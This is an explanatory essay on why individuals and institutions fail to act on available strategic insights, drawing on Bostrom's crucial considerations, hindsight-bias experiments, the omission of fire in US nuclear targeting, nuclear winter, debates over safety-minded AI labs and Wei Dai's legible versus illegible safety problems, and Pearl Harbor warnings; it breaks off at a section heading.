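# Strategic conclusions missed or ignored: how safety efforts fail when the information was available

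## What it means to have an insight and fail to use it

People and institutions often have information that should change their plans, yet carry on as before. Historians of surprise attacks, psychologists and conflict prevention researchers have all studied this pattern, mostly under different names, and writers on AI safety have taken it up more recently. The failure is in the choice of plan, and an organisation that carries out a mistaken plan more skilfully only reaches the wrong result sooner.

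*Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (Nick Bostrom, 2014) describes a hiker crossing a forest with a map, a compass and a heavy load of water. The hiker tries to read the bearing more exactly and works out how much water to pour away to walk faster and still have enough to arrive. Then the hiker notices that the compass magnet has come loose, which means the needle may now point anywhere and the work on the bearing is worthless.

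To illustrate the difference in scale with invented numbers, suppose the hiker will find the hut only by staying within ten degrees of the right bearing on either side, and that a sound compass gives a 90 percent chance of doing so. Pouring away the right amount of water might raise that chance by a percentage point or two. With a needle that may point in any direction, the chance falls to 20 in 360, or about 6 percent.

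Bostrom calls a discovery like the loose magnet a crucial consideration, meaning an idea, argument or fact that would overturn the direction of one's efforts if one took it into account. He also gives a more technical definition for someone whose ultimate standard of value stays fixed. In this version, the discovery sharply raises or lowers the expected value of a broad intermediate aim that the person had adopted to meet that standard. The hiker's intermediate aim was to follow the needle, and the wish to reach the hut has not changed.

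A crucial consideration is a reason, and a strategic conclusion is the judgement that somebody ought to draw from it. This judgement concerns the overall situation and should change an actor's goals, priorities or direction, not just the details of execution. "The magnet is loose" is a reason, and "we do not know where we are going, so we should stop" is the conclusion. A hiker might recognise the reason without drawing the conclusion, noting the loose magnet as a fault to mend at home and walking on.

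That hiker has missed a conclusion, because the available facts supported it but nobody with influence drew it. Suppose instead that the hiker leads a party, and someone at the back says they may be lost and ought to stop, but the party walks on. This conclusion was ignored, since somebody drew it and stated it without changing what the party did. The remedies differ, because the solitary hiker needed to think harder and the party needed to listen. An ignored conclusion also usually leaves a memo or a witness, whereas a missed one leaves only the facts, and a later writer has to argue that those facts supported it. Claims about missed conclusions are therefore easier to make up after the event and deserve more suspicion.

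### The chain from facts to action

A usable insight has to pass six links, and each can break in its own way.

1. Facts: nobody makes the relevant observation, or nobody keeps a record of it.
2. Inference: people hold the facts but never ask what they imply for the plan as a whole.
3. Belief by those who decide: the people in charge hear the conclusion and think it wrong or exaggerated.
4. Transmission: the conclusion stays with a person or department that has no power to act on it.
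5. Decision: the people in charge accept the conclusion and still choose the old course, because a change would cost them too much or would work only if others changed too.
6. Sustained action: the new course begins and then lapses when money, attention or its supporters move on.

Superiors normally have to receive a conclusion before they can reject it, but subordinates who guess that their superiors won't believe it may decide not to send it.

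*Why Surprises Catch Us Off Guard* (Walsh, 2026) reports on research into strategic surprise that attributes more failures to inference, and fewer to the first link, than people might expect. People who think too abstractly fall back on stereotypes and assumptions, while people who think too concretely miss patterns and trends. Both groups can go wrong even with good facts, so collecting more information may not prevent their mistakes.

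A sound conclusion leads to lasting action only if all six links hold, so the chain can be unreliable even when each link is fairly good. If each link held 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only about 26 percent of the time (0.8 to the sixth power). Perfecting facts and inference while leaving the other four links unchanged would raise the figure to 41 percent. Real links are hardly independent. An organisation that punishes bad news probably damages belief, transmission and decision together, and an open crisis may repair several links within a day. The percentages are therefore only an illustration, but they show why an institution can invest heavily in analysis and see little change in what it does.

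### Four tests for calling a case a failure

A disaster with a warning somewhere in the files does not yet show that anyone failed to use an insight. The case has to pass four tests:

- The information existed at the time.
- It reached someone able to act, or could have reached them.
- It favoured a different action.
- That action was feasible.

Dated documents can often settle the first two. The third is harder because it depends on what all the evidence of the time favoured, and a warning can be right about a danger without making a change of course worthwhile. If the party is on a well-marked path, they should keep walking even though the loose magnet is real and everyone knows about it. Bostrom gives another reason for care, which is that crucial considerations can form chains in which each one reverses the direction of the one before, so a further consideration may have reversed the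 one that somebody neglected. One of the partial remedies on Bostrom's slides is to assume that a new consideration changes a plan's expected value by less than it seems to.

Feasibility depends on time, money and authority. A party that knows it is lost may still have no better option than to walk on if night is falling and there is no shelter nearby. A case that fails one of the tests may still involve calamity or bad behavior, but it isn't an example of an insight that someone had, or could have had, and didn't use.

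### Hindsight bias

All four tests require judgements about the past, so they are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to judge it as more foreseeable than it was. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe it as an inability to recapture the uncertainty that people felt before the event. They report more than 800 scholarly papers on it, in fields that include labour disputes, medical diagnosis and terrorist attacks.

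The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff began this line of research with his doctoral dissertation. He recalls in *Judgment and Decision Making* that he drew heavily on Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 history of Pearl Harbor, which examined how people came to blame the naval commander, Kimmel, for missing signals buried in noise. Signals are the reports that point to the real danger, and noise is the many irrelevant or misleading reports that arrive with them.

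Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) contains three experiments. In the first, students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups read the same passage with a last sentence that gave one of the outcomes as the true one, so for three of these groups the "true" outcome was false. One passage described the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. These are the mean estimates, in percent, from groups of 20 students:

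| Outcome | Students who read no outcome | Students who read that this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8 | 57.2 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3 | 38.4 |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3 | 48.0 |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3 | 27.0 |

Fischhoff ran six versions with four events: this war, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two cases from psychotherapy. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read an outcome gave it a higher probability than students who had not. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points. Reading that something had happened roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and the effect was larger for outcomes that had looked less likely beforehand.

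The students' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they thought mattered. One sentence in the passage says that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed that the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among students who believed that the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 among those who knew no outcome. This may be the more troubling result for anyone who studies ignored warnings, because later investigators have to pick out the relevant report from many others.

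Fischhoff grants that some of the shift could be learning, since an outcome is evidence. Someone who learns that the Gurkhas won may be right to think better of their chances in such wars. But in his second and third experiments the students' task was to leave the outcome out, so learning cannot excuse their errors. In the second, he told 80 students to answer as they would have done had they not known what happened, and the reported outcome still gained 9.2 points. In the third, 94 students had to guess the answers of other students who had not known the outcome, and the gain was 8.7 points. Neither figure differs significantly from the original 10.8.

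Fischhoff also cites a study in which people estimated the chances of various events during President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao, and later tried to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had. Later psychologists treat such distorted memory as one of three components of hindsight bias, as *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* explains. The other two are the impressions that an event was inevitable and that one could have foreseen it, and any of the three can occur without the others. All three can affect an inquiry, since its witnesses may misremember what they expected and its members may judge the disaster to have been more inevitable and more foreseeable than it was.

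This finding has a mixed replication record. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the successful replication, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues repeated it with 431 people in Brazil for a 2025 preprint, *Hindsight Bias*, and found no difference between the groups, though an exploratory analysis that pooled all comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The other failed replication, from 2024, has a nearly identical design to theirs, including the same added questions about depressive symptoms, so the two may not be independent.

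Reviews suggest that hindsight bias is real but modest. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found a mean effect of 0.39. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, had earlier combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, or about 0.35 on the same scale. They called this small and estimated that the bias would change the decisions of between 0 and 27 percent of people, depending on the task and on what they learned about the outcome. A shift of ten points won't make a far-fetched warning seem obvious, but it could easily decide a close case, and arguments about whether somebody should have known tend to be about close cases. Telling people about the bias does little to reduce it, so an investigator does better to rely on what people wrote down before the event than on what anyone,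 including the investigator, now feels they should have seen.

### Selection on failures

Even an investigator with no hindsight bias would have a skewed sample. Inquiries and journalists search the files for ignored warnings after a disaster, but nobody searches the same way when nothing has happened.

In a hypothetical group of 200 factories, engineers at 100 write alarmed memos about fire, and no manager acts on them. Ten factories burn down, and investigators find an ignored memo at nine of them. This looks damning, but 91 other managers ignored the same kind of memo and had no fire. The memos were informative, since factories with one burned nine times as often as factories without, but the investigators could not learn this from the files on the ten fires. They would need the other 190 files, which would also show the rate of false alarms.

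Those unopened files may include successes too. If one manager had read the memo and rewired the building, there would have been no fire and no inquiry, and people might well have remembered the engineer as an alarmist. A collection of famous disasters therefore has too few warnings that came to nothing and too few that worked. It can show step by step how a conclusion went unused, but it provides little evidence about how often that happens, or about whether the people who ignored a warning were using a bad rule or had followed a reasonable one and been unlucky.

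### Predictable surprises and the warning-response gap

Two existing concepts describe much of this kind of failure. One is the predictable surprise, which Bazerman and Watkins set out in their 2004 book *Predictable Surprises*. They define it as an event that takes people by surprise "despite prior awareness of all of the information necessary" to anticipate it. Typically, the problem grows worse over time, at least some people know about it, and a remedy would cost money now but bring benefits only later. Their two main cases are the September 11 attacks and the collapse of Enron, and they look for causes in human biases, institutional failures and the influence of special-interest groups.

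Their remedy for managers has three steps, which West, in *Best In Brief*, gives as recognition, prioritisation and mobilisation. Recognition covers facts, inference and belief. Prioritisation is roughly the decision, and mobilisation is the action that follows. Transmission has no step of its own, so if an engineer has recognised the danger but the board has not, the organisation seems to count as half recognising it. The longer chain is more useful for finding which step failed.

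The concept is also exposed to both of the biases just described. People can know only in hindsight that the information they had was all they needed. An early blog review, *Predictable Surprises, by Bazerman and Watkins* (2005), complained that the book's case rested substantially on just two examples. Both are disasters, and adding more disasters would not have helped much. The argument lacks a set of comparable threats that people knew about and neglected without disaster.

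In the field of conflict prevention, George and Holl (1997) observed in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* that specialists disagree about how much preventive diplomacy should cover but agree that it cannot succeed without early warning. The warning-response gap is the distance between receiving such a warning and acting on it. Much of the later research aimed to improve forecasts, on the tacit assumption that governments would act on them promptly if they were accurate enough. The forecasts improved, but complaints that nobody used them continued.

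In *Systemic Disconnects*, Wulf and Debiel (2010) asked why regional bodies such as the African Union make so little use of their own warning systems. One problem is transmission, because decision-makers receive general reports on possible violence when they need information specific to the choice in front of them. Wulf and Debiel also blame rigid institutions and a lack of capacity. But they think the most important deficiency is probably that governments are unwilling or unable to react, and some governments deliberately keep the regional bodies weak at early warning. This is a problem for any scheme that treats supplying facts, transmitting them and acting on them as separate links, because here a failure of decision also reduces the supply of facts.

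In *Warning Without Response*, Monnier, Benett and colleagues find much the same gap between warning and response in armed conflicts, of which there were more than 60 in 2024. Decision-makers ask for more certainty before they act, mandates are ambiguous, and nobody has settled in advance what level of risk should trigger a response. Sometimes no one is in place to respond quickly. In other cases a system detects the start of violence but gives no clear idea of its causes, so even a willing government would not know what to do. By the four tests, these last two situations are not obviously failures to use an insight, since no better action may have been feasible.

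The two concepts differ mainly in their starting point: a predictable surprise is traced back from a disaster to the information that was available, while the warning-response gap is traced forward from a warning to what people did or failed to do. Researchers studying the gap can therefore, in principle, count every forecast, including forecasts of events that never happened. This makes the gap the better guide to how often warnings go unused, though it doesn't show whether they should have been used. Monnier and colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that a dollar spent on prevention returns between 26 and 75 dollars in countries that have not yet had a conflict. That is a strong argument for spending more on prevention in general, but a minister deciding whether to act on a particular warning needs to know how far to trust it. Wulf and Debiel judged that the models of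 their day could not produce truly accurate forecasts for moderately stable countries, so some of the gap may reflect officials' justified doubts.

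## Conclusions that nobody drew from known facts

Research on the warning-response gap starts with cases where somebody gave a warning. Sometimes nobody gives one, because the relevant facts are on record but nobody has put them together. Decades can pass before anyone draws the conclusion, even when the facts are public and the reasoning takes only a step or two.

Division of labour is one reason nobody draws such conclusions. An engineer may know that a certain bomb would set a city on fire, and a meteorologist may know that enough smoke would block the sun. Neither has made a mistake, but nobody will conclude that the bomb could change the weather until somebody considers both facts together. Specialists also tend to work towards a goal that someone else set, and they can become very good at reaching it without asking whether it is the right one. In most trades they would soon learn from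 the results, as a builder does when roofs leak, but nobody can start a nuclear war to test a plan for fighting one. Few institutions pay anyone to look for an objection that would make the institution's work pointless.

### Fire damage in nuclear war plans

American war planners knew from Hiroshima that atomic bombs start fires. Yet for about half a century they counted only blast damage when estimating what their weapons would destroy. Lynn Eden set out to explain why in *Whole World on Fire* (2004).

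The omission was large. According to Eden, a 300-kiloton weapon bursting above the Pentagon on a clear day would set 40 to 65 square miles ablaze within tens of minutes. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004), a collection of declassified documents, cites a 1990 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency in which fire damage reached two to five times as far as blast damage. Since area grows with the square of the radius, fire would damage 4 to 25 times the area that blast would.

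Eden traces the habit to the Air Force's wartime doctrine of precision bombing, which focused on particular buildings and what it would take to knock them down. After the war, surveyors went to Hiroshima and Nagasaki with instructions to measure blast, and some complained in their reports that fire damage made this harder. In 1953 the staff of a nuclear test in Nevada made a house highly fire-resistant so that they could observe the effect of blast on it more clearly. By then Air Force analysts had a numerical system that predicted blast damage quite accurately, but they had no such system for fire, and their experiments were not going to produce one.

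Eden calls this way of working an organisational frame. Her definition, which the historian of technology Hughes quotes in a review of the book, covers "what counts as problems, how problems are represented" and which solutions are acceptable. A frame also affects hiring. In a 2005 letter to Physics Today, Harold Brode, a physicist who had spent decades studying nuclear blast, wrote that structural engineers helped to develop the targeting method but no comparable experts on fire did. Eden considered whether the planners had found fire too horrible to think about, but she saw no sign of it.

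The planners' immediate goal made the omission hard for them to see. Eden (2020), in *U.S. Planning for Pandemics and Large-Scale Nuclear War*, explains that they try to achieve a set "damage expectancy" for each class of target, for example a 90 percent probability of severe damage to large industrial buildings. If a simulation shows that only 70 in 100 buildings would be severely damaged, the planners can assign more or different warheads, or move the aim points.

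Leaving out fire inflates the number of warheads required. Suppose that one warhead has a 70 percent chance of destroying a building by blast, and that warheads succeed or fail independently. A second warhead raises the chance to 91 percent (1 − 0.3²), so 100 buildings need 200 warheads. If fire would have destroyed two thirds of the buildings left standing after the first explosion, one warhead each would have met the goal, and half of the 200 would have been unnecessary. (The figure for fire is invented, and fire would matter much less against a missile silo.) A planner could check every step of the blast calculation without finding an error, because the error lies in what the goal counts as damage. The formula also leaves out civilian deaths.

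Several people did recognize that fire would add to the damage from blast. In 1952 analysts at RAND, then the Air Force's civilian research arm, wrote that a five-megaton bomb on a city would cause a firestorm as far as four miles out, and officials up to President Truman heard their findings. In 1957 an adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission reported that a Pentagon study had recommended counting "bonus" effects such as fire and using smaller weapons, and that the Pentagon had destroyed all copies. When the military drew up its first unified plan for nuclear war in 1960, the Secretary of Defense, the Chief of Naval Operations and the White House science adviser objected that it counted only blast. The planning staff answered in 1961 that firestorms "may or may not occur".

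This is partly a case of an ignored conclusion rather than a missed one, because a defence secretary stated it and his planners rejected it. But by 1961 nobody had worked out how to predict fire well enough to put it in a plan. Brode turned to that problem in the late 1970s, and in 1983 he and Richard Small argued that planners could predict fire damage about as reliably as blast damage. The military came close to adopting their method, but in the early 1990s Vice-Admiral Michael Colley, the deputy director of the planning staff, cancelled the research. He later explained that "fire is gravy" and needed no measuring.

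Zimmerman, a physicist who reviewed Eden's book with some hostility in 2005, thought the omission understandable because no reliable calculations of mass fire existed before the 1980s. He also accused her of alleging a conspiracy, which she denied, and he later apologised for misstating the weapons in her main example. His point about the calculations is serious. Brode answered that early targeting might have been different if researchers had put as much effort into fire as into blast, which suggests that the missing calculations were partly a result of the omission. The science isn't settled either. In *Response to My Critics*, Eden (2006) admits that she treated it as closed while experts were still arguing, and that her side may yet turn out to be wrong about the physics.

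Whoever is right about how predictable firestorms are, it was a mistake to use one method to estimate both damage to targets and deaths. Colley's remark is reasonable for a planner who has to be sure of destroying a factory and can sensibly leave out any effect that may not occur. But leaving out fire makes the figure too low for a president who wants to know how many people an attack would kill. In 1957 an aide told Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that successful strikes would cause Russian casualties in the tens of millions. The aide was reasoning from blast, and Burr notes that fire would have raised the number.

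### From burning cities to a colder climate

A better example of a conclusion that nobody drew is that all this fire could affect the climate. The military knew that nuclear weapons burn cities, and atmospheric scientists knew that particles high in the air reduce the sunlight that reaches the ground. Earlier studies of the atmosphere after a nuclear war had concentrated on radioactive fallout and damage to the ozone layer. In 1982, 37 years after Hiroshima, Paul Crutzen and John Birks published *The Atmosphere after a Nuclear War*. They estimated how much smoke the fires would produce and concluded that it could darken much of the Northern Hemisphere for weeks. Much of their case was simple arithmetic about what would burn.

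Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan then modelled the effect on temperature. Their 1983 paper, usually called TTAPS after their initials, introduced the term "nuclear winter" to a wide public. They estimated that using even a fairly small part of the existing arsenals against cities could keep land temperatures below freezing for months, including in summer.

Scientists still disagree about how much a nuclear war would cool the planet. Models from later in the 1980s, which represented winds and oceans better, mostly gave milder cooling. Since 2007 a group that includes Toon and the climatologist Alan Robock has argued that even a war between India and Pakistan could cool the whole planet for years. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled a similar war and found that far less soot would rise high enough to do this. Rain soon washes smoke out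 of the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere can stay for years. The cooling therefore depends on how much fuel a modern city contains, how fiercely it burns, how much soot the fire makes and how high the soot goes. In a 2025 assessment, the US National Academies found large uncertainties at several of these steps and called for better data and models.

Most of those open questions are about fire, which war planners had set aside as too hard to predict. A serious military programme on city fires in the 1950s might have led someone to ask about the smoke much earlier, though one run by structural engineers might not have. The dispute doesn't excuse the failure to ask sooner, because a government deciding how many weapons to build or how many cities to target had reason to want to know about even a modest chance of worldwide crop failure.

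### Bostrom's ladder

Finding a neglected consideration doesn't guarantee a better decision, because another consideration may reverse the conclusion again. Bostrom calls these chains of reversals deliberation ladders. His main example is about funding nanotechnology, which here means building machines and materials molecule by molecule. Some of the steps come from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*.

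| Consideration | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology could improve medicine, manufacturing and clean energy. | Fund it. |
| Armies or terrorists could use it to make new weapons of mass destruction. | Do not fund it. |
| Someone will develop it anyway, and if responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will do it. | Fund it. |
| Responsible people are already ahead, so more money would only leave less time to prepare. | Do not add funding. |
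| Serious preparation begins only once a huge project is under way, and a project that starts earlier takes longer. | Start a huge project at once. |
| Superintelligent AI or universal surveillance could remove the danger if it came first, and the world must face the risks of those technologies in any case. | Oppose extra funding. |
| Opponents would make enemies among scientists, and a small group can hardly change a national budget. | Work with the scientists and argue for safeguards. |

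The recommendation reverses in every row. The case for a huge project is the least obvious, so here is an example with invented numbers. A project that starts now might take 20 years. One that starts in ten years could build on other advances and take only 12, finishing in year 22. The early project delivers the technology two years sooner but gives people 20 years to prepare instead of 12, provided they don't start preparing until the project begins.

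Two of the steps, that someone will develop nanotechnology anyway and that the world must face the risks of AI in any case, depend on the same assumption. Bostrom calls it the technological completion conjecture, which holds that people will eventually develop every generally useful technology unless civilisation collapses. Anyone who rejects it loses the basis for both steps. Other steps depend on matters that a person could investigate, such as who is ahead. A reader who feels overwhelmed halfway down the table can at least ask which premise the argument depends on most and try to check it.

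Bostrom thinks such ladders are rarer in private life. Billions of people have tried to raise healthy families and learned from the results, but someone trying to benefit everyone who will ever live has almost no experience to go on, and may not even be sure what the goal means.

He also raises the obvious objection that a thinker who stops climbing the ladder has no reason to think it ends there, and so no clear reason to trust the recommendation reached at that step. Suppose three considerations remain undiscovered, and each independently has a one in five chance of reversing the recommendation. The present recommendation survives if the number of reversals is even, which happens about 61 percent of the time. With ten such considerations, the figure is barely above 50 percent. Someone who expects to find many more such considerations has little reason to prefer any course of action to its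 opposite.

Bostrom says he has no crisp answer, but he offers six partial remedies. He suggests expecting each new argument to matter less than it first seems to, avoiding hasty action, especially irreversible action, and investing in more analysis. People who are unsure which moral theory is right could imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and do what the delegates would agree on. Someone whose aims are only partly altruistic could give more weight to the other aims, or to nearer ones, until the altruistic reasoning becomes more stable. The last remedy is to improve civilisation's ability to think about such questions before adding to its power.

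A chess player can't calculate every line to the end of the game, so they look some moves ahead, then stop and judge the position by rough features such as material and the safety of the king. Bostrom looked for similar signposts in strategy, which are quantities that are probably good to increase and that a person can recognise from a distance. He favoured international cooperation and faster progress on controlling AI, but found it very hard to tell whether faster economic growth would be good or bad.

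These remedies reduce the harm from errors but don't show that the ladder of considerations ends, and Bostrom concedes that a later consideration could count against even the last remedy. Delay can also do harm. A group that waits for certainty while others develop the technology has in effect chosen to let them continue. The remedies work best where a cautious and reversible option exists, and some of the hardest cases don't have one.

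Investing in analysis at least gives somebody the job of looking for objections. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson argue for strategy research, which they define as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal". It comes after research on what to value and before research on tactics. In their model, it is most valuable when a community broadly agrees on its goal but can't tell which actions help, do nothing or do harm. They placed work on existential risk (risks to humanity's survival or long-term potential) at that stage. Progress is slow at first because nobody has identified the right questions. Each answer then raises several new questions, and eventually research on tactics becomes a better use of effort.

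They wrote partly to explain why they were founding Convergence, an organisation for this kind of research, so they had an interest in the conclusion. They also argue that strategy research is less likely than direct action to do harm, since its recommendations are general and leave time for correction. That seems too generous, because the decision to measure nuclear weapons by their blast was also general, and it misdirected specialists for decades. Their argument is more convincing as a case for having some people question the goal than for trusting the answer those people reach.

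### The argument over founding safety-minded laboratories

The claim that responsible people should build advanced AI first has a long history. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, originally wanted to speed up advanced AI, assuming that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky gave up that assumption within a few years, but for roughly another decade the institute expected that it, or a group much like it, would build the first safe superintelligent system. The founders of OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021 also gave safety as a reason for building powerful AI themselves.

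Critics say that such ventures speed up what their founders fear. A new laboratory attracts money and talent to the field, and its success encourages others. The newcomer may also leave the leading project less time for caution. Bostrom wanted the leading AI project to be years ahead of the next, so that it could slow down near the end and add safety measures. A capable newcomer shortens that lead unless it becomes the leader itself. Some history supports the criticism. Shane Legg first came across the idea of human-level AI in a 2000 talk by Yudkowsky. Ten years later he co-founded DeepMind, after Yudkowsky had introduced the founders to Peter Thiel, who became an early investor.

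Defenders reply that this confuses building AI with talking about it. The talk and the introduction could have happened without any plan to build a system, and in 2000 Yudkowsky did not yet think AI was dangerous. DeepMind took a very different technical approach from the institute's, so it probably wasn't racing the institute. The same publicity that interested Legg also helped create the field of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. On this view, the question is whether alignment gained more from the publicity than it lost through faster AI progress.

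Another defence is that someone will build the technology regardless, so it's better if careful people do. But nearly everyone thinks they are careful and their rivals are reckless, so the argument persuades too many people. A small team working fast and in secret also has few ways to discover its mistakes. Cryptographers have published proofs that widely used systems were secure, and others found years later that the proofs relied on a false assumption, even though experts with every incentive to break those systems had openly reviewed them. Defenders answer that experts do build fairly secure systems, and that one group's overconfidence doesn't show that nobody can know when a design is safe.

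How much founding a careful laboratory sped up AI depends largely on what its founders, staff and investors would have done otherwise. It may have made little difference if they would have joined a less careful laboratory, but it probably sped up the whole field if they would have worked on something else. Nobody can observe what they would have done, and the models of races covered later only show how the answer depends on the assumptions. The history shows that people worried about AI helped to bring its developers together, but it is much weaker evidence that powerful AI arrived years earlier as a result.

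### When solving a visible problem may do harm

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for more than twenty years, makes a related argument about research in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it, and illegible if it is obscure or falls into a common blind spot. The argument assumes that leaders are unlikely to deploy a system while they can see an unsolved problem. Solving a legible problem therefore removes an obstacle to deployment and leaves less time to work on the illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on legible problems may do little to prevent an existential catastrophe, or may even do harm, while making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

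Suppose a company will deploy a very powerful system as soon as it has solved every problem its leaders can see. At the present rate, solving those problems will take six years, but solving the hidden ones will take eight, so the company will deploy two years too early. If more researchers work on the visible problems and finish in five years, the company will deploy three years too early. If those researchers instead persuade the leaders that the hidden problems are real, the company will wait until year eight.

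When readers asked for examples of legible problems, Wei Dai mentioned AI systems that help terrorists build biological weapons or openly say they want to exterminate humanity. Examples of illegible problems are harder to give, since most people who hear one will think it isn't a real problem. *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a follow-up post, lists several candidates, including the human tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the danger that AI systems will be poor at philosophy when people rely on them for safety research.

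Several commenters disputed the assumption that leaders would delay deployment over known problems. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Others expected competition to push companies into deploying systems with known and serious faults. Wei Dai answered that the argument still works for any problems that would delay deployment. Fixing a fault that wouldn't delay deployment doesn't hasten it, so the fix is simply an improvement. The argument therefore has to be applied one problem at a time, and a researcher needs evidence about which faults would stop a particular company from releasing a system.

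Another commenter distrusted any argument that a plain improvement is bad because other people will react badly to it. Wei Dai replied that the usual case against making AI more capable has a similar form, since a more capable system does damage only if somebody then deploys it too soon or fails to secure it. The commenter had already distinguished the two cases by noting that capabilities research directly builds the dangerous thing. The commenter was more worried that work on visible problems often makes hidden ones worse, and gave training models on human ratings of their answers as the main example.

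Working on legible problems can also help with illegible ones. Wei Dai attributes to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, the view that people need to learn how to align today's models before they can align much more capable ones. Some problems may also become legible only gradually, and working on them could be a good way to show others that they exist. Both arguments weaken the advice to leave legible problems alone, though neither shows that the present division of effort is right.

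Readers also disagreed about whether the argument was new. Wei Dai was struck that nobody seemed to have written down such simple reasoning in two or three decades of work on AI risk, and took this as a sign of how bad people are at strategy. One commenter had found the argument obvious, and pointed to a 2023 talk in which the researcher Buck Shlegeris chose his projects by similar reasoning without using these terms. Wei Dai replied to another commenter that people who understand the argument only tacitly can't explain to others why they should change direction.

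The exchange also produced a possible explanation for why people miss simple inferences while mathematicians complete long and difficult ones. From any state of knowledge, there are far more possible next steps than people to try them, and nobody can tell in advance which will be easy and useful. Specialists pick a rough direction and try what they can, so they may miss an easy step on the way to a hard one. If so, an idea's simplicity in hindsight is poor evidence that somebody should have had it.

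One commenter concluded, more bleakly, that anyone who properly allows for undiscovered considerations should admit they have no idea which interventions on AI risk do good. Wei Dai partly agreed, and favoured stopping AI development first and then patiently looking for what people have missed, because stopping changes the world least and so leaves the least room for surprises. This is close to Bostrom's advice to avoid irreversible actions, but it requires governments and companies to agree to stop, and individual researchers have to choose their projects in the meantime. After reading the post, one commenter reported caring slightly less about preventing the use of AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. If companies would have released their systems with or without protections against such attacks, doing less work on those protections makes the attacks easier and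 gains no time for anything else.

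## When it is reasonable to discount a warning

People in authority, such as admirals and health ministers, regularly receive warnings, mostly about things that never happen, and every response takes money and attention away from something else. Someone who sets most warnings aside may therefore be following a sensible rule, even if one of them later proves correct. Historians have argued at length over whether this defence applies to the American commanders at Pearl Harbor.

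### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

On 7 December 1941, Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the US Pacific Fleet at its base in Hawaii. The attack killed more than 2,400 Americans, according to the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's main diplomatic cipher for more than a year, and officials in Washington expected war within days. Roberta Wohlstetter's history of the attack argues that it came as a surprise because the reports pointing to Hawaii arrived among many that pointed elsewhere, and most of the Hawaii reports had another plausible meaning.

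| Report | Who had it | What else it seemed to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report the ships in each part of Pearl Harbor. | Intelligence officers in Washington, who did not pass it to Hawaii | Routine curiosity, since Tokyo asked about ships in other ports too |
| Tokyo told its ambassador in Washington that talks had to succeed by 29 November, after which things would happen automatically. | A small circle in Washington | An attack somewhere, most likely in Southeast Asia |
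| Japanese warships changed their radio call signs, and American analysts lost track of the carriers. | Naval intelligence in Hawaii and Admiral Kimmel, the fleet's commander | The carriers were in home waters, as during earlier silences |
| Japanese diplomats began destroying their codes. | Washington and Kimmel | War was near, but not necessarily in Hawaii |
| Radar in Hawaii showed a large group of aircraft on the morning of the attack. | A junior Army officer | American bombers due from California |

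Some of the other readings of the warning signs before Pearl Harbor were correct. Japan did attack Southeast Asia, and bombers were on their way from California. Wohlstetter wrote, as quoted by History News Network, that there was "a good deal of evidence available to support all the wrong interpretations", and that these interpretations looked wrong only after the event. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* adds that other intelligence pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. Earlier alerts had come to nothing, and American planners could hardly believe that Japan would start a war it had no hope of winning.

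Nobody saw all of these reports together. According to *Pearl Harbor*, Stanford University Press' summary of Wohlstetter's book, security rules kept some reports from people who could have used them, and ordinary bureaucracy slowed others. In the Navy, the intelligence office mostly collected and distributed reports, while the War Plans Division judged what they meant.

Kimmel did receive a general warning. On 27 November the Navy Department told its Pacific commanders to consider its message a "war warning" and to expect a landing within days in the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula or possibly Borneo. The message, reprinted in *Pearl Harbor Warnings* (OLLI at George Mason University), did not mention Hawaii. *More to the Story* (Stobie, 2007) defends this estimate, pointing out that Japan attacked most of these places on the first day of the war and Borneo about a week later. Japanese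 troops were fighting in Malaya nearly two hours before the raid on Hawaii began. The estimate deserves more credit than it usually gets, although its accuracy about Malaya did little to help the fleet in Hawaii.

### The objection that the decisive information was missing

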